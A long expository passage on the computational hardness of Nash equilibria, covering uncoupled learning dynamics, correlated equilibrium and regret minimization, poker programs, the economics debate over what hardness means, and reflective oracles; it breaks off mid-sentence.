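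Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players respond sensibly, so better reasoning about one's own payoffs doesn't avoid the problem. Players lack the information they need to reach equilibrium. An earlier result showed that players who know their own payoffs and everyone's strategies have enough information to be in equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the same information is not enough for them to reach it.

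Some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's payoffs reveal the other's. Some of the random rules that Hart and Mas-Colell studied in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) also reach approximate equilibria almost surely. In the known rules of this type, players who find that they could do better switch to a random action, and the others keep their current one. This amounts to exhaustive search, which can take a very long time in a large game.

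### How much the players must tell each other

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that players who start out knowing only their own payoffs cannot always reach even an approximate equilibrium quickly. In their setting, Alice knows only player 1's payoffs and Bob only player 2's, and each player has *N* actions. Alice and Bob may toss coins and compute for as long as they like, but to agree on an ε-Nash equilibrium, for some small constant ε, they must exchange at least *N*ᶜ bits, where *c* is a positive constant. The proof hides the end of a path in a graph, as the PPAD reductions do, but splits the description of the graph between Alice and Bob so that neither can follow the path alone.

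An action chosen from *N* possibilities conveys about log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits if *N* is 1,024. If an uncoupled rule converged in a few rounds, Alice and Bob could simulate it in a short conversation. The number of rounds must therefore grow at least like a power of *N*. This bound holds however much the players can compute, so it requires no assumption about PPAD.

Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), report that Mika Göös and Rubinstein later raised the bound to nearly *N*² bits, so the players can do little better than send an entire payoff table. Because the table has *N*² entries, this is a serious obstacle only if players have very many actions. With *n* players who have two actions each, however, the number of rounds grows exponentially with *n*.

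Checking an equilibrium takes almost no communication. If someone announces a pair of strategies, Alice and Bob can each check whether their own strategy is a best response to the other's and report the answer in one bit. The announcement can also be short, because Lipton and colleagues' sampling argument shows that some approximate equilibria use very few actions.

### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

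Suppose now that the adjustment rule can depend on the whole game. Milionis and colleagues proved that even this isn't always enough, using a game with three actions per player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

With the row listed first, the action pairs (1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) are all equilibria. Only one player changes actions between each pair and the next, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The last pair connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy pairs, however, is a solid region with no hole. A continuous rule keeps nearby points together, so it cannot draw the whole region onto the loop, just as a disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

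The theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that every rule fails from some starting points. It applies only to rules that are continuous, memoryless and free of randomness, that leave every equilibrium where it is, and for which some measure of progress falls along every path and has the same value all around the loop. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a much simpler rule, picking one equilibrium and heading straight for it, reaches equilibrium from everywhere, even in this game. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because the rule doesn't treat all points on the loop alike.

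The game also depends on coincidental ties. Milionis and colleagues had shown that in games without such ties, a rule that heads for a chosen equilibrium meets their full definition of convergence. They also have an impossibility result that still holds when the payoffs change slightly, but it concerns rules that must settle on exactly the set of ε-Nash equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09.

A rule that moves players straight toward an equilibrium is not a theory of learning, since the players have to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues made this objection precise by showing that computing a single step of the rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The direction of the step defines a line that contains an equilibrium. Along that line, the conditions for equilibrium have only one unknown, so a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

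They conjecture similarly that if a rule converges in all games and each of its steps takes polynomial time, then P = PPAD, so every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. This doesn't follow from the older hardness results, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress. Since progress never reverses, the steps form a graph without loops, so finding an equilibrium would belong to PLS as well as PPAD, which complexity theorists doubt. The full conjecture remains open, and they showed that it can't be settled by one common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its output at chosen points.

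### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed a more general kind of equilibrium in 1974. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can dare or swerve. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: dare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1: dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other swerves. In the third, each player swerves with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, and they crash one time in nine.

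Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player what to do. If the other player obeys, a player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, and gets an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore do best to obey, and each earns 5 on average. A probability distribution over joint recommendations is called a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow their own recommendation when the others follow theirs.

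Let *a* be the probability that both swerve, *b* that only player 1 dares, *c* that only player 2 dares, and *d* that both dare. When player 1 is told to swerve, obeying is worth at least as much as daring if 6*a* + 2*c* ≥ 7*a*. Simplifying this and the three similar conditions gives

- *a* ≤ 2*c* and *a* ≤ 2*b*, so that players told to swerve obey
- 2*d* ≤ *b* and 2*d* ≤ *c*, so that players told to dare obey

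The probabilities must also be at least 0 and sum to 1. All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a solution, including the one with the highest total payoff. That total, 12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c*, is largest when *a* = 1/2, *b* = *c* = 1/4 and *d* = 0, which gives each player 5.25.

The linear program for a correlated equilibrium has one unknown, a joint probability, for each combination of actions, and one inequality for each way a player could swap one action for another. Two players with 100 actions each give 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 inequalities, which is a routine size for a linear program. A Nash equilibrium has to meet the same inequalities, but the players must also randomize independently, so each joint probability must be a product of two individual ones. Correlated equilibrium drops that requirement, which removes the products that made the problem hard. As *The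 Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, linear programs easily find correlated equilibria in games where Nash equilibria are intractable.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem guarantees that correlated equilibria exist. But in 1989 Hart and David Schmeidler proved this without a fixed-point theorem, using the minimax theorem, which can be proved with linear programming.

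### Regret

Players can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator by learning from regret. Suppose two people play Chicken ten times. Both swerve in five rounds, only player 1 dares in two, and only player 2 dares in three. Player 2 earns 30 + 4 + 21 = 55. Daring every time would have earned player 2 56, from 7 in each of the eight rounds in which player 1 swerved and nothing in the other two. The difference of 1 is player 2's regret, or 0.1 per round. Player 1 earned 50 and could not have earned more by always daring or always swerving.

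The record of play is a joint distribution, with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0. It violates only the condition *a* ≤ 2*b*, by 0.1, which equals player 2's regret per round. So if both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

With more than two actions, the kind of equilibrium that play approaches depends on which kind of regret is low. External regret compares a player's total payoff with the total from always playing the best single action. Swap regret compares it with the total from applying the best rule for replacing actions, such as "play C whenever I played A, and leave the rest alone". *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) states the general result that, after *T* rounds, the average of play is a correlated equilibrium up to an error equal to the players' largest swap regret divided by *T*. Low external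 regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one action before hearing the recommendation. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

Such algorithms are simple. Hedge, for example, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its external regret after *T* rounds with *K* actions is at most √(*T* ln *K* / 2), whatever the opponents do. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 107, or 0.011 per round. Hedge is uncoupled, but this doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the guarantee is about average play and a set of equilibria larger than the set of Nash equilibria. Milionis and colleagues note that the players' strategies can cycle or become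 chaotic even while the averages converge.

Against an arbitrary opponent, regret that grows like √*T* is the best possible. But when all players use such algorithms, their strategies change gradually, so each can partly predict the next round. Researchers used this to lower the growth of external regret to *T* to the power 1/4 in 2015, to a power of log *T* in 2021, and to log *T* a year later. In August 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) showed how to keep each player's total regret below a fixed limit however long they play. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently presented a similar algorithm with a much smaller limit. When regret stays below a fixed limit, the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/*T*.

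Earlier algorithms predicted that the next payoffs would equal the last ones. The new ones also extrapolate trends. With two players, Abbadi and colleagues start from three times the last value, minus three times the one before, plus the one before that. If an action's last three values were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, this predicts 0.16. They blend in older predictions so that errors don't build up. Games with more players need longer extrapolation, because a change in one player's strategy can pass through all the others before it affects that player again.

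The limit is large, though. For two players with ten actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the formula gives about 37,000, and Hedge's guarantee is better for roughly the first 300 million rounds. The results also assume that all players use the algorithm and that each learns what each of their actions would have earned. Correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret, and the best bound on swap regret that Abbadi and colleagues cite still grows, though only like the square root of log *T*.

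### Poker

In two-player zero-sum games, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. If each player's external regret is at most ε per round, then each player's average payoff is within ε of the best possible payoff against the opponent's average strategy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the two average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

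Poker programs rely on this fact. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization, which tracks regret separately at each decision a player might face. Keeping these regrets low keeps the regret for the whole game low, so a program can play against itself and average its strategies without writing out the enormous payoff table. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly. Their strategy loses less than a thousandth of the basic bet per hand, even to a perfect opponent. DeepStack and Libratus then beat professionals at the no-limit game, which is far larger.

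Newer programs still use this approach. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (March 2026) describes an agent from a company that trains poker players. The agent combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning to approximate equilibrium play in two-player no-limit hold'em. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

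An equilibrium strategy is a sensible goal here because it can't lose on average against any opponent if the players take turns in each seat. However, another strategy might win more. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, notes that counterfactual regret minimization does not exploit weak opponents as a human would.

With three or more players, the guarantee disappears even if the players' winnings sum to zero. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a third player with no choices covers the others' gains and losses, so finding equilibria is as hard as in general games. Finding one also wouldn't guarantee good results, because the other players might be following a different equilibrium.

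Programs can still play very well without this guarantee. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, using self-play based on regret minimization and search during the game. The evidence for its strength was its winnings, as no theorem showed that its strategy was close to an equilibrium. Many researchers still begin with two-player games. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) reached the top of the public two-player rankings of a strategy game with hidden information, and its developers left team and multiplayer versions for later.

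## 2006 to 2026: the dispute over what hardness does to the concept

After the hardness proofs, several computer scientists argued that economists should stop treating Nash equilibrium as a general prediction of what people do. *The Tractability of Market Equilibria* (2009), a blog post, quotes Kamal Jain's version of the argument: "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." Daskalakis and colleagues included the same line, with "probably" added, in the journal version of their proof. Economists mostly kept the concept. The two sides disagree partly because economists use it for several purposes, and hardness matters for only some of those purposes.

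### The laptop and the market

Daskalakis and colleagues set three requirements for an equilibrium concept that is meant to predict behaviour: every game should have such an equilibrium, it should be a believable account of what a group would do, and an efficient algorithm should be able to find it. Nash's theorem shows that Nash equilibrium meets the first requirement, which is a large part of why it became the standard. But if players can't reach an equilibrium in some games, the prediction fails in those games, so the concept isn't universal. Papadimitriou called its universality "problematic" for this reason in a 2010 talk, *Computing Nash equilibria*. Jackson went further in *The Work of Constantinos Daskalakis*, a profile for the International Mathematical Union, and wrote that in a practical sense Nash equilibria "do not always exist".

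The argument assumes that groups of people are no better than computers at finding equilibria. Roughgarden defends this assumption by arguing that, although nobody fully understands how a person settles on a strategy, there is no reason to think a program couldn't simulate the process efficiently, at least roughly. A group's behaviour is a series of such decisions and interactions, so a program that can simulate each person can also simulate the group, in polynomial time if the numbers of people and interactions are polynomial. A market that quickly found an equilibrium in every game would therefore give us a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. Adding traders hardly helps, just as faster machines hardly help an exponential algorithm.

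Hardness causes trouble for both justifications Nash gave in his doctoral thesis. One was that large populations learn from experience, but a computer could simulate that learning, so it is subject to the same hardness. The other was that rational players who know the whole game could deduce what rational players would do and act on it, but players can't deduce a solution they have no time to compute. One might reply that a theory of ideal rationality needs only a computable solution, and that speed is a practical matter. Aaronson (2011) argues at length against that general view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, which includes economic rationality among its topics.

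In a 2018 Communications of the ACM article by Neil Savage, Papadimitriou counted "three strikes" against Nash equilibrium: the original hardness proof, the later results on approximate equilibria, and those on players who know only their own payoffs. He concluded that the concept has "very serious credibility problems". Rubinstein added that real players aren't looking for an equilibrium, since each just wants a high payoff. If an algorithm designed to find an equilibrium can't, selfish players are even less likely to reach one by accident.

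### Hard games and real markets

In The Week's *Could economics benefit from computer science thinking?*, Ben Golub, an economist who studies networks, welcomed the challenge from computer science but pointed out that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, so its results can seem more sweeping than they are. People may have set up real markets, on purpose or not, in ways that make the computation easy.

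An example in Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 commuters each choose between two routes. If you cared exactly who took which route, describing your preferences would take 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰. But you probably care only about how crowded your route is, in which case 200 numbers are enough, one for each combination of your route and the number of other people on it. Daskalakis and colleagues call such games "anonymous" and report that, for any fixed ε, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in a broad class of them.

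Small changes to the traffic model, however, can make an equilibrium hard to compute again. Suppose each driver picks a route through a network, and the travel time on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that such games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. His proof uses a total that adds up, for every road, the travel time with one driver, with two, and so on up to the actual number. When a driver switches routes, this total changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time.

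For example, say the travel time in minutes is 2 times the number of drivers on road A, and 3 times the number on road B. If two drivers both take A, each trip takes 4 minutes, and the total, which adds A's time with one driver to its time with two, is 2 + 4 = 6. If one driver switches to B, that driver's trip drops to 3 minutes and the total falls to 2 + 3 = 5. Every switch that shortens a driver's own trip lowers the total, and there are finitely many outcomes, so the drivers must eventually stop switching.

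Roughgarden calls this a rare existence proof that comes with a proof of convergence. But in some of these games, the drivers need exponentially many switches to reach such an equilibrium, whatever order they move in, and finding one is PLS-complete. If all drivers have the same routes available and costs don't jump too sharply with each extra driver, they get close to equilibrium in polynomial time. If drivers have different routes available, even getting close is PLS-hard. Golub's reply can therefore succeed, but someone must first check the details of the game.

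Noam Nisan, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that people who expect a game to reach equilibrium now have to explain why it would. Customs that evolved slowly may have steered people toward games whose equilibria are easy to find, but Nisan doubts that this helps with online trading and dating sites, which are games that were designed recently.

Arguing case by case conflicts with an aim of game theory. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Game and Economic Theory*, game theorists always try to develop general approaches rather than analyze each problem separately. With Golub's reply, they can keep many individual predictions, but they have to give up the idea that Nash's theorem alone justifies them all.

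### Optimization is hard too

Kreinovich also responded to Savage's article, in a letter to the editor titled *When to Hold 'Em*. Kreinovich agreed that competitors don't always behave as Nash equilibrium predicts, and that hardness makes the concept less useful than Nash might have hoped, but pointed out that ordinary planning is hard too. Finding a company's most profitable plan is NP-hard in general, even with no competitors. Researchers still work on optimization despite this, looking for clever algorithms for the particular problems they have.

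I think the comparison is fair as a defence of studying equilibria. If hardness alone were a reason to drop a concept, economists would also have to drop the profit-maximizing firm. The comparison is a weaker defence of using equilibrium to predict behaviour. A company that finds a plan within 5 percent of the best one has most of what it wanted, and the plan remains good. In a game, each player's improvement changes the problem for everybody else. In Matching Pennies, for example, sensible adjustments can keep the players cycling through the same strategies.

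Consumers also face a hard problem, since spending a fixed budget as well as possible is NP-hard when goods come only in whole units. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues ran laboratory markets with three goods and money, and found that market prices pushed people's budget problems toward the most difficult cases. This is the opposite of what Golub suggested might happen, though the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. They also conjecture that the difficulty may help an equilibrium exist. A market for indivisible goods may have no equilibrium if everyone has the same tastes and a tight budget. But some people put more effort into solving hard problems than others, and the resulting differences between them may be enough to restore an equilibrium.

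### What an existence theorem is used for

Roughgarden notes that many interpretations of equilibrium involve somebody working one out, either the participants or the person designing the system. Hardness casts doubt on those interpretations. The same test, asking who has to find the equilibrium, can be applied to each use of an existence theorem:

| Use | Who has to find an equilibrium? | Does hardness weaken it? |
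|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | The players, by reasoning or trial and error | Yes, unless the game is small or has helpful structure |
| Advising players or designing a system | The adviser or designer | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| Providing a benchmark | Nobody, if the aim is to test given behaviour for stability | Only when the benchmark is the equilibrium itself |
| Showing that a definition is not empty | Nobody | No |
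| Supporting other theorems | Nobody | No |
| Opening a computational question | Whoever takes up the question | No, since hardness is one possible answer |

Poker gives some evidence about whether equilibria predict how people play. MIT News reported that professionals at two-player poker tend to play close to the calculated equilibrium, especially if they have read about it, while professionals at three-player poker don't seem to be in equilibrium. The article presents this as support for Daskalakis's view that people don't find equilibria that computers can't. But the two-player professionals could learn from books, so their play shows that people adopt an equilibrium once somebody has computed it, not that they would have found it themselves. The hardness theorem also applies to three-player games as a class, so it doesn't establish that any single game, such as three-player poker, is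 hard.

Designers have an advantage over people who make predictions because they can choose the game, so hardness is a reason for them to pick different rules. Roughgarden says that a system people will use should be easy to run and should not require its participants to do difficult calculations. The algorithm that matches new doctors to hospitals, for example, is easy to run.

Economists can often use Nash equilibrium as a benchmark without computing an equilibrium. To find out whether the behaviour they observe under some institution is stable, they only need to calculate what each person could gain by acting differently. Myerson's test for a proposed reform works this way. But economists do need to compute equilibria when they estimate a model's parameters by comparing its equilibria with data.

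The remaining uses don't depend on computation. A theorem about what happens "in every equilibrium" would be empty for a game that had none, and Nash's theorem rules this out, however long an equilibrium would take to find. Lipton and colleagues' sampling argument, for example, relies on an exact equilibrium that nobody has computed. Nash's theorem also makes Jackson's remark that equilibria don't always exist misleading, even with the qualification "practical", since the proof that equilibria are hard to find itself relies on their existing in every game.

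Roughgarden asks whether the hardness result means we should discard Nash equilibrium and answers "Of course not", but adds that more tractable concepts are likely to suit some contexts better. Daskalakis described three ways forward to MIT News, all of which he was pursuing: identify families of games whose equilibria are easy to compute, replace Nash equilibrium with another concept, or settle for approximations.

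### Asking only that nobody does their worst

If players can't be expected to choose their best actions, it seems natural to ask less of them. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied a requirement that is about as weak as possible. Each player chooses one action without randomizing, and that action can't be strictly worse than all the player's other actions, given what everyone else does. A player with ten actions therefore always has at least nine acceptable choices.

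Even finding an outcome in which no player chooses their worst action is intractable in games with many players, where circuits compute the payoffs because a full table would be too large. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete, as it is for equilibria without randomizing. With two actions per player, this is expected, because avoiding the worst action means choosing a best one. In Matching Pennies, for example, the loser has always chosen the worst action. The new result is that the problem is just as hard for any larger fixed number of actions. In potential games, which include Rosenthal's traffic games, such an outcome always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete.

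The difficulty comes from requiring something of every player at once. Suppose we require only a fraction α of the players to choose from the top fraction β of their actions. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find such an outcome if α is at most β, and that finding one is NP-hard if α is larger.

If every player picks one of ten actions at random, each has at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding their worst action, whatever the others do. So on average at least 90 percent of players avoid it, and a computer that keeps drawing random choices will soon find an outcome where at least 90 percent do, but guaranteeing 91 percent is NP-hard. The same reasoning shows that it is easy to find an outcome where 10 percent of players choose a best action, though guaranteeing 11 percent is NP-hard.

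Some economists consider a solution concept plausible only if it is tractable. Ahunbay and colleagues point out that this standard rules out any concept that keeps all players from their worst actions, at least in pure strategies. This could suggest that the standard is too strict, but predicting that no one plays their worst action is a stronger claim than it sounds. With 1,000 players, the prediction must hold for all of them at once, and each player's choice can change which action is worst for the others.

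The result also depends on forbidding players to randomize. If every player mixes evenly over all their actions, each expects the average payoff of those actions, which is never less than the worst, and nobody has to compute anything. Correlated equilibrium assumes much more rational players, yet Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed that it remains tractable even for most kinds of games with short descriptions. Lowering the standard of rationality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a concept tractable. Letting the players' choices be correlated, or accepting that some players will do badly, can help more.

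There are exceptions here too. In one class of games where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, an outcome in which no player makes their worst choice always exists and is easy to find, but deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which no player randomizes is NP-complete.

### What economists did

Some economists had raised the objection themselves. In a 2005 paper excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Robert Axtell called the traditional picture of an auctioneer computing prices for a whole economy "an implausible conception" because of the computing time it would take. He proposed a model in which small, temporary groups trade among themselves. This process always settles down, but the outcome depends on who traded with whom, and the trading changes the distribution of wealth along the way.

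*Can Markets Compute Equilibria?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, explained the computer scientists' critique to economists. In its example, consumers want goods in fixed proportions, as in Scarf's circling markets, and the fastest known methods for finding equilibrium prices take time exponential in the number of goods.

Roughgarden wrote in 2009 that economists can be reluctant to accept criticism based on computational hardness, though he thought many of their reasons were good. In 2017 the economist Andrew McLennan told Quanta Magazine that economists know people often don't play equilibria, but have no theory of how precise their predictions can be. He hoped the hardness results would prompt them to develop one, and wished that colleagues took more interest in computer science.

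Nash's standing in the profession doesn't seem to have suffered. When he died in May 2015, nine years after the hardness proof for two players, the economics blog Digitopoly wrote that he had perhaps had the single idea that most influenced economists. The following February, the economist Brad DeLong recommended an article about Daskalakis's critique (DeLong 2016, *Must-read*).

Teaching materials now cover the hardness results alongside Nash's theorem. The *Handbook of Game Theory*, a standard reference work, has a chapter on them, Papadimitriou's *The Complexity of Computing Equilibria*, which introduces Nash's theorem as one of the most influential existence theorems in mathematics. A lecture from a 2025 economics course on MIT OpenCourseWare presents correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as alternatives to Nash equilibrium that might be easier to compute. Remarks and course materials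 like these don't show how often economists now check whether a game is tractable before they predict its equilibrium, but they suggest that the profession adopted the hardness results without giving up Nash equilibrium.

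## 2015: reflective oracles and their two-way link to Nash equilibria

Game theorists describe a game by listing its players and treating everything else as part of the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues found this unsatisfying because real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. They wanted an agent that could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its surroundings and still reason about them perfectly. To define one, they needed an infinite-dimensional version of the fixed-point theorem in Nash's first proof. The resulting agents play Nash equilibria.

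The idea grew out of online discussions. In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) credited this variant of the oracle to a comment by Christiano, and the link with Nash equilibria to one of Taylor's own comments.

### Programs that predict each other

Suppose two programs with unlimited time and memory play Matching Pennies, and each has the other's source code. (Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that this is possible.) Neither program uses randomness, so each makes a fixed choice of heads or tails. Whatever the two choices are, one program loses, and it would have switched if it had correctly predicted the other's choice. So the two programs can't both predict correctly.

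If each program makes its prediction by running the other's code, neither ever finishes, because player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley poisoned by guessing what Westley expects him to think. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who noticed the problem in the 1980s. He pointed out that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game, and concluded that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

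A player with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that decides whether any ordinary program eventually stops, can predict an opponent that is an ordinary program. But the player can't use it to predict an opponent that also has a halting oracle, because the oracle gives no answers about programs that use it. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but the opponent could have the stronger oracle too. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a similar problem in the theory of prediction. No deterministic oracle can compute the best predictor for the class of processes defined with its help. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also enlarges the class, and it can't compute the best predictor for the larger class.

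An oracle that gives only definite answers cannot correctly predict every program that can query it, because a program could query the oracle about itself and do the opposite of the answer. No program can solve the halting problem for the same reason.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle randomize. Their programs can toss coins, with any rational probability of heads, and can call an oracle *O*. A query (*M*, *p*) consists of a program *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Assume for now that *M* halts with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

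- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 for certain.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 for certain.

If the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. The definition is circular because *M* may call *O* as it runs, so the right answers depend on the oracle's own answers.

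The program *M* = 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.5) is a version of the liar paradox. It queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite of the answer. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below 1/2, *M* would return 1 more than half the time, and a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 for certain, making *x* equal to 1. If *x* were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make *x* equal to 0. Only *x* = 1/2 is consistent, because *M* then returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may randomize.

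As Wyeth and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin. The oracle can still give definite information about *M*, because it always answers 1 to the same query with the threshold 0.49 and 0 with the threshold 0.51.

If a program *M* returns the opposite of *O*(*M*, 0.3), the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. If *M* returns *O*(*M*, 0.5), the oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, so more than one oracle satisfies the definition, just as a game can have several equilibria.

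The comparison gates in the proof that equilibria are hard to find can likewise output any allowed value when their two inputs are equal. Finding consistent values for circuits with such gates is PPAD-complete, according to lecture notes from MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024).

Every call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, even when a program repeats a query. Without this rule, a player in Matching Pennies could make the same query as the opponent, get the same answer the opponent will act on, and choose the move that beats it. With fresh randomness, one player's answer gives no clue to the other's.

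Later versions of the definition also cover programs that may run forever. In Kusum's version, each program has a number *q* such that the oracle answers 1 to every threshold below *q* and 0 to every threshold above it. *q* must be at least the probability that the program returns 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, *q* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

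A program can approximate *q* by binary search, as Wyeth and colleagues describe. It queries the oracle with the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate *q* to within about a thousandth. Neither program has to run the other, so they can predict each other without endless simulation.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues look for two lists of numbers at once. One list contains query(*M*, *p*), the probability that the oracle answers 1, for every program *M* and rational threshold *p*. The other contains eval(*M*), which is meant to be the probability that *M* returns 1. Programs and rational numbers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the two lists together form one infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each such sequence is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube. The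 cube is convex, and compact if convergence means that every coordinate converges.

A rule *F* then assigns to each point a set of points (query′, eval′). The condition on query′ comes from the definition of a reflective oracle: query′(*M*, *p*) is 1 if eval(*M*) is above *p*, 0 if eval(*M*) is below *p*, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The condition on eval′(*M*) depends on the first step *M* takes, with the state after that step treated as a new program:

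- After an ordinary computing step that leads to the state *N*, eval′(*M*) = eval(*N*).
- After a coin toss, eval′(*M*) is the average of eval over the two possible states, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails.
- After a call to the oracle, it is the average over the states that follow the answers 1 and 0, weighted by the oracle's probabilities in the list query.
- If *M* halts at once and returns 0 or 1, eval′(*M*) is the number it returns. (For any other output, every value is allowed.)

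*F* meets Kakutani's conditions. Each set *F*(query, eval) is non-empty and convex, because the conditions defining it restrict each coordinate separately, either to a single number or to the whole interval from 0 to 1. To check that the graph is closed, we take a converging sequence of points and a converging sequence of members, one from each point's set. The conditions on eval′ are equations between continuous expressions, so they still hold in the limit.

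The conditions on query′ still hold in the limit, even though they involve a jump. If eval(*M*) is above *p* in the limit, it is above *p* from some stage onward, so query′(*M*, *p*) is 1 from then on and also in the limit. The same argument works for values below *p*, and if eval(*M*) equals *p* in the limit, every value is allowed. Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that belongs to the set assigned to it.

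The list query now describes a reflective oracle, provided eval(*M*) is the probability that *M* returns 1. Fallenstein and colleagues show by induction on the number of steps, *T*, that eval(*M*) is at least the probability that *M* returns 1 within *T* steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0 within *T* steps. If *M* halts with probability 1, these bounds converge to the same number as *T* grows. If *M* may run forever, a gap can remain between them, which leaves freedom to choose *q*.

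For the liar program, we can leave out the intermediate states and keep two numbers, *x* for query(*M*, 0.5) and *e* for eval(*M*). The rule sends *e* to 1 − *x*, and sends *x* to 1 if *e* is above 1/2 and to 0 if *e* is below 1/2. Repeating it from *x* = 0 and *e* = 1 gives (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) again. The fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), but as with Nash's map in Matching Pennies, repeating the rule doesn't lead there. The proof gives no other procedure for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues later proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, though none is computable.

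Fallenstein and colleagues prove something slightly stronger. For any set of queries and any answers chosen for them in advance, there is an oracle that gives those answers and is reflective on all the other queries.

### From an oracle to an equilibrium

Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1. It has a program *W*(*a*) that simulates what would happen if it took action *a*, and a utility function *u* that rates each outcome between 0 and 1. *W* can include uncertainty about the world by picking one of the agent's hypotheses at random and simulating it. The agent can't run *W* many times and average the results, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating this agent.

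Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a program *E* that runs *W*(1) and *W*(0) once each and returns 1 with probability

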